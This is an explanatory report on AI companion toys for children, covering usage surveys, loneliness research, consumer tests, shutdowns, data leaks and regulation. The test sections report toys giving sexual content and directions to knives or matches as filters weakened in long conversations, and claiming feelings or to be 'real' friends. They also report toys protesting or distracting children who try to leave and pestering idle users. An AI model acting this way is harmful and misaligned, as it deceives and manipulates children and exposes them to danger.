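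The London parents sound keener on AI toys than the American ones. Most parents and educators in the Cambridge project thought the toys could help children's communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." The London parents lived mainly in disadvantaged areas and had a real toy to judge, while the Americans were mostly well off and had only a description. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Many of the London parents still worried about what the toy recorded and where the recordings went, and focus group participants repeatedly complained that people don't trust technology companies to do the right thing.

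### What older children report

Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that advises families on media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

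Use of AI chatbots and companions rises quickly with age. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports use by 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds. About a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds use AI at least weekly.

Because the figure combines chatbots and companions, a nine-year-old who once asked ChatGPT for a joke counts the same as one who talks to a character every night. Few of the children seem attached to AI. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of the whole sample named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that children may be using AI as a tool, like a search engine, which nobody would expect them to love. If so, we can't infer from these figures that children won't become attached to products designed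 to be loved.

The Jed Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils in the same age range. NPR reports that nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This category is also broad, and would presumably include the 15-year-old who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades.

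Gallup's survey with Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab separates companionship from other uses, but its youngest respondents are older. Gault (2026) reports in the 404 Media article *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

| | Common Sense Media | Jed Foundation | Gallup |
|---|---|---|---|
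| Ages | 9 to 17 | 9 to 17 | 15 to 22 |
| Respondents | 1,211 | 5,500 | About 16,000 |
| Where | United States | Schools in the United States | 16 countries |
| Any use of AI | 65%, in their free time | 90% | 82% had looked up information |
| Companionship | Combined with chatbot use | Combined with use when distressed | 33% |

Differences in the questions may partly explain the gap between 65% and 90%, since homework wouldn't count as free time. A survey by Young life, a Christian youth organisation, gives some support to Gallup's 33%. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) says that more than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed in 11 countries had an AI companion, and that most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

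Most of the AI companion users in Gallup's survey also have human friends. About 93% of all respondents reported at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% used AI as a companion, 26% of the sample would still have both an AI companion and a strong in-person friendship, which is almost four in five companion users. Almost half of companion users in Australia rated their relationship with the AI as high quality, but only 12% of those in Poland did.

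### Lonely before or lonely after

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. A girl who changes schools and knows nobody might start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. A boy might get so absorbed in a chatbot that he stops going out and loses touch with his friends. Depression might make a third teenager lonely and also keep her up late talking to a chatbot on her phone. All three would say in a survey that they were lonely and had an AI friend. Asking 16,000 people once instead of 1,000 makes the association more certain but doesn't help to distinguish between these explanations.

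The same problem affects the Jed Foundation's finding that pupils who turned to AI when they were in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who runs the charity's research, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributed to these problems or whether pupils already in distress were more likely to use it. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks preliminary data from other researchers suggest both. Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment with adolescents didn't answer the question either.

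In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = .03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

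This is good evidence that using AI can make people lonelier, but it isn't evidence about AI friends, because 84% of the participants used AI most often for productivity. Some described asking other people for help they would normally have got from AI, so the loneliness may come from small requests that no longer go to a person. The participants also knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see friends. The findings don't rule out the reverse effect, in which lonely people turn to AI for company.

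Children with imaginary friends tend to be less shy than others, though people have long made a similar assumption about them, that they have nobody else to talk to. The adults in India described earlier reasoned this way. Since there is no clear link between imaginary friends and loneliness, there is no need to work out which causes the other.

For AI companions there is a link, at least among the 15- to 22-year-olds Gallup surveyed, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the worry as an old prejudice. The two kinds of friend may also attract different children. Inventing Nobby the businessman takes imagination and months of effort, which may suit a child who is already interested in people, while opening an app takes neither. Axios' *AI companions* quotes the online safety company Aura calling AI "the new imaginary friend", but the comparison overlooks that children invent imaginary friends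 themselves.

### From a teenager's phone to a toddler's bear

These surveys are weak evidence about toys for toddlers, partly because teenagers usually choose a chatbot themselves, while an adult buys a two-year-old's toy. A teenager might turn to an AI companion because of loneliness, but a toddler is more likely to get one because her parents are busy, like gadgets or hope she will learn something. Even a full explanation of the link in teenagers therefore might not apply to toddlers.

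The conversations differ too. A 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT for reassurance about a test knows roughly what it is and can close it, but a three-year-old offering a toy a pretend present may not know where its voice comes from or be able to make it stop. That could make the toy's effect on her stronger, though it could also be weaker if she treats it like her other toys and a parent is sitting beside her.

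The mechanism Zhao and colleagues suggest might also apply to AI toys. When a child asks a plush rocket why the moon is following the car, she isn't asking her father. It would take a study of families with young children to find out whether this reduces conversation at home or gives the two of them something to talk about afterwards.

There is very little research on young children and AI toys. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found seven studies of toys for children aged five and under, with little or no evidence about the toys' effects. The youngest children in the Cambridge play sessions were three, so the sessions don't cover one- and two-year-olds, the age when many children are most attached to a blanket. Children aged six to eight also get little study because they are too old for early-years research and too young for the surveys by Common Sense Media and the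 Jed Foundation. Some have tried AI toys in Seattle or designed characters with ToyTalk, but those sessions can't show how many children of that age have an AI companion at home or how often they use it.

A survey of parents could start to fill both gaps by asking how often the child uses an AI toy, who else is in the room, and what the child used to do at that time of day. Parents would be less reliable about whether the child is lonely or what the toy means to her, since many don't know about their child's imaginary friend.

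## Product tests and reports of companions that failed or were withdrawn

Parents often don't know what an AI toy says to their child. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cites a nationally representative poll in which a third of parents whose children use AI toys weren't sure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. Consumer groups test what the toys can say by buying them and having adults question them, often for longer and more pointedly than a child would.

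### A bear that got worse the longer it talked

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades, mostly about hazards such as lead and small magnets. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group also bought four toys with chatbots: Grok, a rocket from Curio; Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a face on a screen; and Robot MINI, which couldn't stay online long enough to test. The researchers looked at inappropriate content, features that prolong use, privacy and parental controls. They raised sensitive subjects both early in a conversation and during longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

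In short conversations, the three working toys mostly dodged questions about sex, drugs and violence or told the researchers to ask a grown-up. Kumma's answers were the least careful, and it said where to find several dangerous household objects. In long conversations, it discussed sex explicitly and introduced ideas the researchers hadn't mentioned. The researchers had brought up the subject and acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. But a child might repeat a word heard on the playground, and Kumma tended to expand on whatever was said to it.

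Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. After an hour of conversation, the developer's instructions are probably a small part of the model's input, and a subject that comes up gradually may never produce a line that a filter would catch.

Miko 3 avoided this problem because it didn't retain what it was told. When a researcher said his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer. Murray and colleagues point out that this may make the robot less engaging but also makes inappropriate topics less likely to come up. A toy that remembers the conversation makes a better companion but is easier to steer toward such topics, and a child who wants a friend is likely to talk to it the longest.

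A year later, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, report results for six of them:

| Toy | What the testers found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers and help with finding dangerous objects, and its filters weakened as conversations went on |
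| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Failed in the same ways, with explicit answers for the second year running |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 | Protested less than before when testers said goodbye, and has a setting that turns the chatbot off |
| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | Listened whenever it was on, and took unexpected photos of a researcher even in a mode meant to prevent this |

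Kumma improved after unusual pressure. The day after the 2025 report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules and FoloToy stopped selling the bear, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The bear was back on sale within weeks, and PIRG found that it no longer gave the answers that had caused trouble. In 2025, Alilo also heard about its toy's failures and told NBC News that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". PIRG concluded in 2026 that whatever Alilo had changed was not enough.

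Some toys with a language model can therefore keep their filters from weakening, at least in conversations as long as those PIRG tested. But Kumma's pass in 2026 shows only that the testers didn't find a way to make it fail, whereas a single explicit conversation proves that a toy can have one.

Miko told Giella that PIRG had said its platform had the most consistent safety guardrails, and that the platform beat leading general-purpose models on Miko's own child-safety benchmarks. Outsiders can't check an internal benchmark, and general-purpose models are a low standard for a children's toy. When Common Sense Media tested the Miko 3 using an account that gave the child's age as eight, the toy suggested several dangerous places to jump from and added only a reminder to be safe.

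### "Dear best buddy"

The toys behave more consistently when they talk about friendship than when they talk about sex or matches, the subjects that attract most of the headlines. Miko's website described Miko 3 as "built to be your new best friend", and the box contained a card addressed "Dear best buddy". Kumma introduced itself as "your best AI friend" and Grok as "your cheeky rocket buddy". Robot MINI said only one line before its connection failed, but it too called the researcher "my buddy".

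PIRG sees potential benefits in children's use of chatbots, especially for personalised help with learning (The National, 2025). But it objects to presenting the toys as friends, which early-years practitioners in the Cambridge consultation also thought unsuitable. Parents seem to agree. In the Common Sense poll, 70% said it was extremely or very important for an AI toy to help their child learn. Only 22% wanted one to be a companion, and 56% said they didn't.

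Common Sense Media tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem, and Bondu (a soft toy that sends parents written transcripts). Its researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13, and adult testers asked the toys set questions and also talked to them freely. The toys claimed to have feelings and to be the user's friend. When a tester told Miko 3 how much they looked forward to their chats, it replied that the chats "make me so happy". It also played along when a tester confessed to a crush. In response to a concern about using it too much, Bondu insisted, "I'm real as your friend."

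Bondu's reply is worse than an ordinary claim of friendship because the tester had given the toy a chance to say what it was, and it used the word "real" instead. A child who is unsure whether she is pretending would get the wrong answer from the toy itself. The children in van Straten's experiment still felt fairly close to a robot after hearing that it had no feelings, so a company might lose little by having its toy answer honestly.

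Common Sense Media concludes that the toys create emotional attachment by design. Its tests show that the toys are designed to use the child's name, refer to earlier conversations and respond with apparent concern, but no child took part, so the tests don't show whether children become attached. Common Sense Media also objects that the toys are always available and never too busy to talk. A silent teddy bear is always available too, but it doesn't make promises. Grem told a tester who trusted it with her thoughts that it would always be there, which its maker can't guarantee.

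### Trying to say goodbye

PIRG's researchers told each toy in several ways that they had to go. Many of the replies were harmless, such as Grok's "Catch you later, space explorer," but Grok sometimes said "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together instead. Miko 3's responses were more insistent. When a researcher asked "Can I go now?", it showed a scared expression, put its hands to its face and proposed another activity. When another said she was leaving, it replied, "No, I'll stay with you as long as you want me to."

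Miko 3 also said it would feel very sad if a researcher went away, but the researcher had asked how it would feel. A language model playing an affectionate robot will probably give a sad answer to that question, so the unprompted protests are better evidence of a problem.

Miko 3 gave the strangest response when researchers said they wanted to play with their friends. It started a music video of a nursery rhyme. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had intended this to keep children from leaving. It could have that effect even if it was a fault, which seems more likely. When one of Common Sense Media's testers mentioned a favourite song by Eminem, the same robot played *Mary Had a Little Lamb* and carried on after the tester pressed stop, so it may have been bad at telling when someone was asking for music.

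Some children complain that their invisible friends won't go away. Unlike an invisible friend, an AI companion can make money for its maker by keeping a child's attention. Miko 3 offered children a daily bonus of virtual gems for coming back and sometimes suggested content that required a paid subscription. Common Sense Media reports that some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month. When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several messages in a row to restart the conversation. One message might help a shy child who has run out of things to say, but several are hard to justify, since the child may just be busy with something else.

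By 2026, Miko 3 was less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation. None of these reports gives a count of goodbyes and protests in either year, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The improvement still suggests that a company can change this behaviour without making the toy useless.

### Twenty-seven per cent of the answers

Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toys' outputs in its assessment as inappropriate for children. This broad category includes content about self-harm and drugs, risky advice, unsafe role play and failure to set boundaries. In the poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes from its tests that the actual rate is much higher than parents report.

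The 27% figure is a share of answers, many of them to questions that adults chose because they were difficult, while the other figure is a share of families. If 27% of a toy's answers in ordinary play were also inappropriate, and each answer were independent of the others, a child who heard ten answers would have about a 96% chance of hearing at least one inappropriate one. Almost every family with an AI toy would have encountered one within an afternoon. Parents surely miss a lot, and may have a narrower idea of what is inappropriate, but they are unlikely to miss nearly all of it, so the rate in ordinary play is probably well below 27%.

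The software meant to keep parents informed was unreliable. In a week when PIRG's researchers used Miko 3 for more than an hour, the parents' app reported 19 minutes. Common Sense Media found that alerts about risky content arrived late and that transcripts left out words without explanation. When a tester using an eight-year-old's account made a series of statements about self-harm, Bondu responded well and flagged the conversation for a parent. Later, it gave the tester information about hazardous household chemicals and did not flag the exchange.

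Measuring how often children hear such things would require a random sample of real conversations, collected with the families' consent and rated by people who don't know which toy was speaking. The companies hold the transcripts needed for this. Even a good estimate wouldn't show whether a bad answer does lasting harm. A four-year-old may ignore an explicit answer she can't understand, but she could act on directions to the knife drawer within a minute. Testers can say that a toy for three-year-olds shouldn't give such directions without knowing how often it happens.

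In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay complains that companies have released the toys "with no regulation and no research". "No research" is slightly too strong, since a few small studies now exist, but none could supply these numbers.

### Off the shelf and on the bed

In late November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, and many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age setting as 16 to 18. By 3 December, according to Fairplay, Amazon had removed toys made by eight brands, including Miko, Curio, Alilo, GoLabs and Ebloma. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop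 AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that Ebloma's toy yeti had directed a tester to batteries and plastic bags. Amazon says that brands must now get approval before they can sell AI toys for children. New York and California have passed temporary bans on selling some of these toys.

Amazon removed brands whose toys behaved well along with those whose toys behaved badly. It removed Miko even though the company's robot had improved. Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 but had delayed its first AI toy by that December. The National quotes Franz urging Mattel to make the delay permanent.

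Taking a toy off a website doesn't take it away from children who already own it, although the coalition also wanted retailers to offer refunds. But a company that loses its biggest retailer may later struggle to pay for the servers its old toys depend on. A child could then lose a companion because of a decision meant to protect other children.

The toy may also change while it is still working. According to the summary of Pendley (2026), *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, "the bear you buy in November may change by February." Kumma changed for the better, but this is awkward for Winnicott's view that a comfort object mustn't change unless the child changes it. The quickest way to make an unsafe AI toy safe is to alter how it talks. Children who preferred their own toy to Hood and Bloom's copy could have it back, but after an update a child has the same toy with a different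 character and no old version to go back to. Keeping the voice, name and remembered facts the same while changing the filters might help, though nobody has tested this with children.

### Endings that a child doesn't choose

In a video that spread widely in China in 2025, a six-year-old girl in Hunan cries as she says goodbye to an AI toy that is failing. The toy offers to teach her one last English word, "memory", and says it will keep their happy times in its memory.

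Children also cry over silent toys that break, but this toy described its own death and made a promise that a broken device probably couldn't keep. The speech may have comforted her, or it may have made the loss more painful by presenting it as the departure of someone who loved her. One short video can't show which, or whether she was still sad a week later. The video also reached millions of people because it was so moving, and videos of children who don't mind when a toy stops working are much less likely to be shared.

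Embodied, a Californian company, sold a robot called Moxie for about $800 as a companion for children aged five to ten. In December 2024, the company announced that it had run out of money after an investment fell through, and that every Moxie would stop working because the robots depended on its servers. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and some parents posted videos of their children in tears. Embodied later released software that let technically capable owners keep the robot running from their own computers.

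A child whose toy rabbit loses an eye still has the rabbit, and a parent can sew on a new eye. Moxie's body was undamaged, but its owners could not get it working again until Embodied released the software. The friendship ended because an investor changed their mind, which a child could not make sense of in the way they might if a friend moved away or found another friend.

In October 2025, Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to characters created by other users, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It limited their daily chat time until then. Several families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with one of its characters. Users under 18 could still use the service to make things such as stories and videos.

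This was a safety measure, and there are good reasons to think it was overdue. It was also likely to be hardest on the teenagers it was most meant to protect, who relied on the service more than those who used it for an occasional joke. A few weeks' notice gave them some time to adjust but didn't give them anyone else to talk to.

A companion can also fail its user without shutting down. A September 2026 study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions found that lost memory and interruptions mattered to users. The findings may reveal little about teenagers who use these services casually, but they make forgetting look more serious than it did with Miko 3. A robot that has never remembered a child's favourite colour is a limited toy, but a teenager who has talked to a companion for a year has, in a sense, lost it when it no longer recognises her best friend's name.

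Imaginary friendships also end, but the child decides when and how. The boy who declared Tompy, his imaginary friend, dead could have brought him back the next morning. Children can also gradually outgrow an AI toy, as they might a blanket, and many probably will. The cases in Hunan and California show only that someone or something other than the child can end the friendship first.

Children also have to learn to cope when real friends move away, but those friends can still call and can usually explain why they left. When an AI companion is shut down, only the company that ran it can explain why, and the child may not have known that a company was involved.

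### Telling a secret to a company

Unlike with a silent bear, the maker of an AI toy may keep a record of what a child tells it. Curio told parents that it deletes recordings promptly but keeps transcripts for 90 days, and its privacy policy named four other companies that might receive children's personal information. Miko's policy allowed it to store biometric data, such as facial scans, for up to three years. PIRG found no privacy information for Kumma.

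The toys also differ in when they listen. Kumma recorded only while someone pressed its paw, and Miko 3 started listening when someone said its name. Grok, a rocket-shaped toy, listened whenever it was on. It surprised the researchers by joining their conversations, once with an opinion about another toy. A toy like this might also overhear a child confiding in her sister.

These policies and designs could lead to leaks, and connected toys have leaked data before. In 2017, security researchers revealed that the maker of CloudPets, soft toys that let children and relatives exchange voice messages, had left its customer database open on the internet. The database held details of more than 800,000 accounts and gave access to about two million recordings. CloudPets had no language model, so most of the recordings were short messages meant for family members.

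In January 2026, the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that anyone with a Google account could log in to Bondu's web portal and read about 50,000 chats between children and the company's toy. The transcripts could include the children's names, their likes and dislikes, and anything else they had told a toy that called itself their friend. Bondu closed the gap quickly after the researchers reported it and said it had found no sign that anyone else had accessed the chats. If that is right, the leak did not harm the children.

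Bondu kept the transcripts partly to let parents see what the toy was saying, which many safety advocates ask for. A company that keeps no transcripts can't leak them, but if a child becomes frightened of the toy, the parents have only the child's account of what it said.

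## What laws and published standards require

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, which bans the sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before. On the same day he signed SB 1119, which lets children use companion chatbots in other forms, such as on a tablet, under certain conditions.

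### California's four-year pause

GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the text of a ban on toys that include a companion chatbot. Nobody may make, sell or exchange such a toy, keep one in order to sell or exchange it, or offer one to a retailer. The text defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban expires on 1 January 2031.

Families who already own such a toy can keep it, and the ban doesn't stop the company from running the servers. But a parent who sells the toy second-hand would seem to break the law, since the ban applies to any person.

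The law's scope depends on what counts as a companion chatbot. It uses the definition in SB 243, California's 2025 law on these products, which covers AI systems that converse in a human-like way, adapt to the user, and can meet the user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. A manufacturer could remove the memory and argue that a toy like Miko 3, which did not retain a favourite colour even briefly, can't sustain a relationship. A court might reject that argument because children also sustain relationships with teddy bears, which have no memory.

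The law exempts video game characters that can talk only about the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to cause an emotional response in the user. Joon's idea of an Alexa with a stuffed toy attached would be hard to classify. ToyTalk's characters wouldn't count as toys because they exist only on a website.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June version of the bill that covered toys for under-18s and defined them by the manufacturer's design or intent. The final wording also counts how a toy is marketed, so a company can't easily avoid the law by setting an age of 16 on a toy it advertises for three-year-olds, as many Amazon listings did. Retailers asked to be liable only if they knew a toy broke the law, but the final text doesn't include this. Someone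 injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Fourteen things a companion mustn't do

SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), the company must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human, and must have a procedure for referring users to crisis services if they mention suicide or self-harm. If the company knows the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and must suggest a break at least every three hours, though few preschoolers will talk to a toy for that long.

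SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, goes much further. As GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets out, companies that let under-18s use a companion must start with these settings, which only a parent can change:

- The companion doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions for safety, user preferences and older teenagers.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A session lasts at most one hour, and the daily total is at most two.

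Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, several of which would cover what testers heard from AI toys. A companion mustn't claim to be conscious or capable of emotion, claim to understand the child because of a special relationship, discourage breaks, or ask for money to keep the relationship going. It also mustn't flatter the child excessively, show romantic interest, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. Bondu's "I'm real as your friend" is probably close to a prohibited claim, and Miko 3's statement that chats "make me so happy" is one.

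The rule on emotions has no exception for pretend play. If a girl tells her toy rocket to be frightened of a dragon and it says "I'm scared!", a lawyer could argue that the character is scared and the chatbot has not claimed to have feelings. This is roughly Mallory's view of chatbots as fiction. But a cautious company might have the rocket say it has no feelings, which would interrupt the game much as Gabbo did when it refused an imaginary present.

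The law covers danger in more detail than ordinary unhappiness. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent, unless that could endanger the child, or connect the child to a helpline. It must tell children in advance that such alerts are possible, which would spare them the surprise Ivy imagined in her comic. None of these requirements apply when a three-year-old says "I'm sad", so Gabbo's cheerful change of subject would probably be legal.

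Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027, but SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors, apparently from January. For the six months in between, California would require disclosure only where a reasonable person might think the companion was human, which would not cover a plush toy. Independent audits start in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including most AI toy start-ups, are exempt until 2032. The other rules seem to cover toys these companies have already sold, because SB 1119 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state.

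Other states have taken up similar measures. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would ban offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In February, Maryland legislators proposed a bill that would require manufacturers to assess child safety before selling an AI toy, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026).

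### Bills in Congress

American toy safety rules cover choking, lead and flammability, but no federal standard covers the AI inside a toy. The Consumer Product Safety Commission told Congress in 2026 that it lacks explicit authority to evaluate mental or emotional harm, according to Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026). The main federal protection is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires a parent's consent before an online service for children collects personal information from a child under 13.

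Duckworth's own bill, which bans nothing, passed a Senate committee on 5 August. Under its published text, *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine would study how AI toys affect children at different stages of development, and two federal agencies would produce a plan within two years. The study could begin to provide the evidence that small play sessions can't.

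A rival House bill, H.R. 8382, would ban the manufacture, import and sale of children's toys with AI chatbots, starting 180 days after it becomes law. Its sponsor, Utah Republican Blake Moore, argues in Ripon Advance's *AI Children’s Toy Safety Act sponsored by Moore* that playing with AI should not count as building real relationships.

The broader GUARD Act would ban AI companions in any form for all minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April, according to Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups object that the bill's language is too broad.

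The House passed a milder package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June. It would require crisis hotline details, "reasonable policies" on matters such as sexual exploitation and gambling, and a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The version a House committee advanced in March also required chatbots to disclose that they were AI and to suggest a break after three hours, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026).

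The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again. Federal action could also weaken California's rules. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), though its effect on a toy ban would depend on the exact wording.

### China and the European Union

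China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Guardians could block particular characters and limit time and spending. The service would have to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use and stop promptly when a user asked to leave. Companies would also have to give notice before taking such a service offline. The final wording may differ from the draft.

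Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age and materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Miko 3's scared face at goodbye might count as exploiting a young child's vulnerability, but significant harm would be hard to prove because nobody has measured how such goodbyes affect children. The EU's new toy safety regulation is closer to Maryland's approach, since manufacturers will have to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess a digital toy. It applies from August 2030, five months before California's pause ends.

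### What developers and doctors advise

OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models. The Assembly committee points out that three of the four toys PIRG tested in 2025 relied on some version of ChatGPT, and questions how companies can market such toys for three-year-olds. A minimum age for app users does little to keep young children from using a model if another company puts it in a toy.

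In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI says its models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. The principles give little guidance on how a toy should play with a four-year-old.

The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP), which represents more than 11,000 physicians, says more bluntly in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that AI companions "are not safe for children" and that parents should strongly consider restricting or removing access. It advises parents to discourage teenagers from using companions until they are mature enough, and to explain that companions are tools, not friends or therapists. Its reasons include isolation, flirtatious content and the loss of practice at disagreement. The last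 of these is close to Suskind's argument about friction.

The advice from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) is a cautious clinical judgement, and most of the evidence behind such worries is about teenagers with phones. AACAP describes companions as programs used mainly on smartphones and doesn't discuss toys. It also recommends using AI tools together with a child, so it doesn't oppose all use of AI by children.

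### The rules side by side

| Measure | Who may have a companion | Disclosure | Distress | Long sessions | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 867, California (from 2027) | No new toys for under-16s | None | None | None | None beyond the ban |
| SB 243, California (in force) | Anyone | Known minors must hear that it is AI | Crisis referral | Break reminder every three hours | None |
| SB 1119, California (mostly from July 2027) | Children, with default limits | Repeated, in words a child understands | Crisis referral, then parent or helpline | One hour at a time, two a day | No claims of emotion or a special bond |
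| GUARD Act (Senate bill) | Adults only | Not human, no professional credentials | Penalties for soliciting self-harm | Covered by the ban for minors | Covered by the ban for minors |
| KIDS Act (passed by the House) | Anyone | AI status, in the March version | Hotline details | Break advice after three hours, in the March version | Study of mental health |
| Chinese draft (December 2025) | Minors, with a guardian's consent | Reminders that it is AI | A person takes over | Reminder after two hours | Easy exit; no design aimed at dependence |
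| AACAP advice | Not children | Parents explain it is a tool | Seek help if mood changes | Parents set limits | Discourage use until mature |

The rules deal best with functions where a failure leaves a record. SB 1119 bars companies from selling a child's information or using personal information from her chats to target advertising, although they may show her a labelled advert based on an interest in a product that she expresses during the session. It also covers disclosure and suicide risk in detail. Legislators have seen failures in all these areas through transcripts, leaks and lawsuits.

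None of the American measures addresses authorship. A companion could choose every game, name every character and decide what is in every imaginary present without breaking any of the rules in the table. The measures also don't protect pretend play, and SB 1119's rule on emotions might discourage it. Parents are unlikely to sue because a toy took control of a child's pretend game, and legislators would struggle to define the offence.

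There are almost as few rules about changing a companion or switching it off. SB 1119 requires a new risk assessment before an update that materially changes a companion, but it covers only severe psychological harms, which probably wouldn't include a child missing the old voice. It also doesn't require a company to warn a child before switching off her companion, though the Chinese draft did require notice. SB 1119 keeps memory off by default, so a companion may not continue yesterday's story unless a parent allows it. This reduces some risks of a long relationship, but it also takes away the constancy Winnicott thought a comfort object needs.

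### A ban or standards

Supporters of the Californian ban mostly want standards too. In *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 867, presents the four-year ban as time to develop safety rules. The children's charity Children Now sponsored the bill, and the American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported it, arguing that children shouldn't be "the testing ground" for these products. The main disagreement is over whether companies may sell the toys while the rules are being developed.

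Some of the evidence for the ban is about other products. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026) cites the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot in an app, which the toy ban wouldn't have covered. Children Now also told the committee that children often treat voice assistants as social agents, but the law exempts many voice assistants. The test results from Kumma and competing toys are more relevant because those toys were sold for young children. However, Kumma's later improvement suggests that a standard could work.

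Think tanks and business groups make the case for standards. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to comply with. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban denies children potentially beneficial technology. The Civil Justice Association of California told the committee that vague definitions invite lawsuits.

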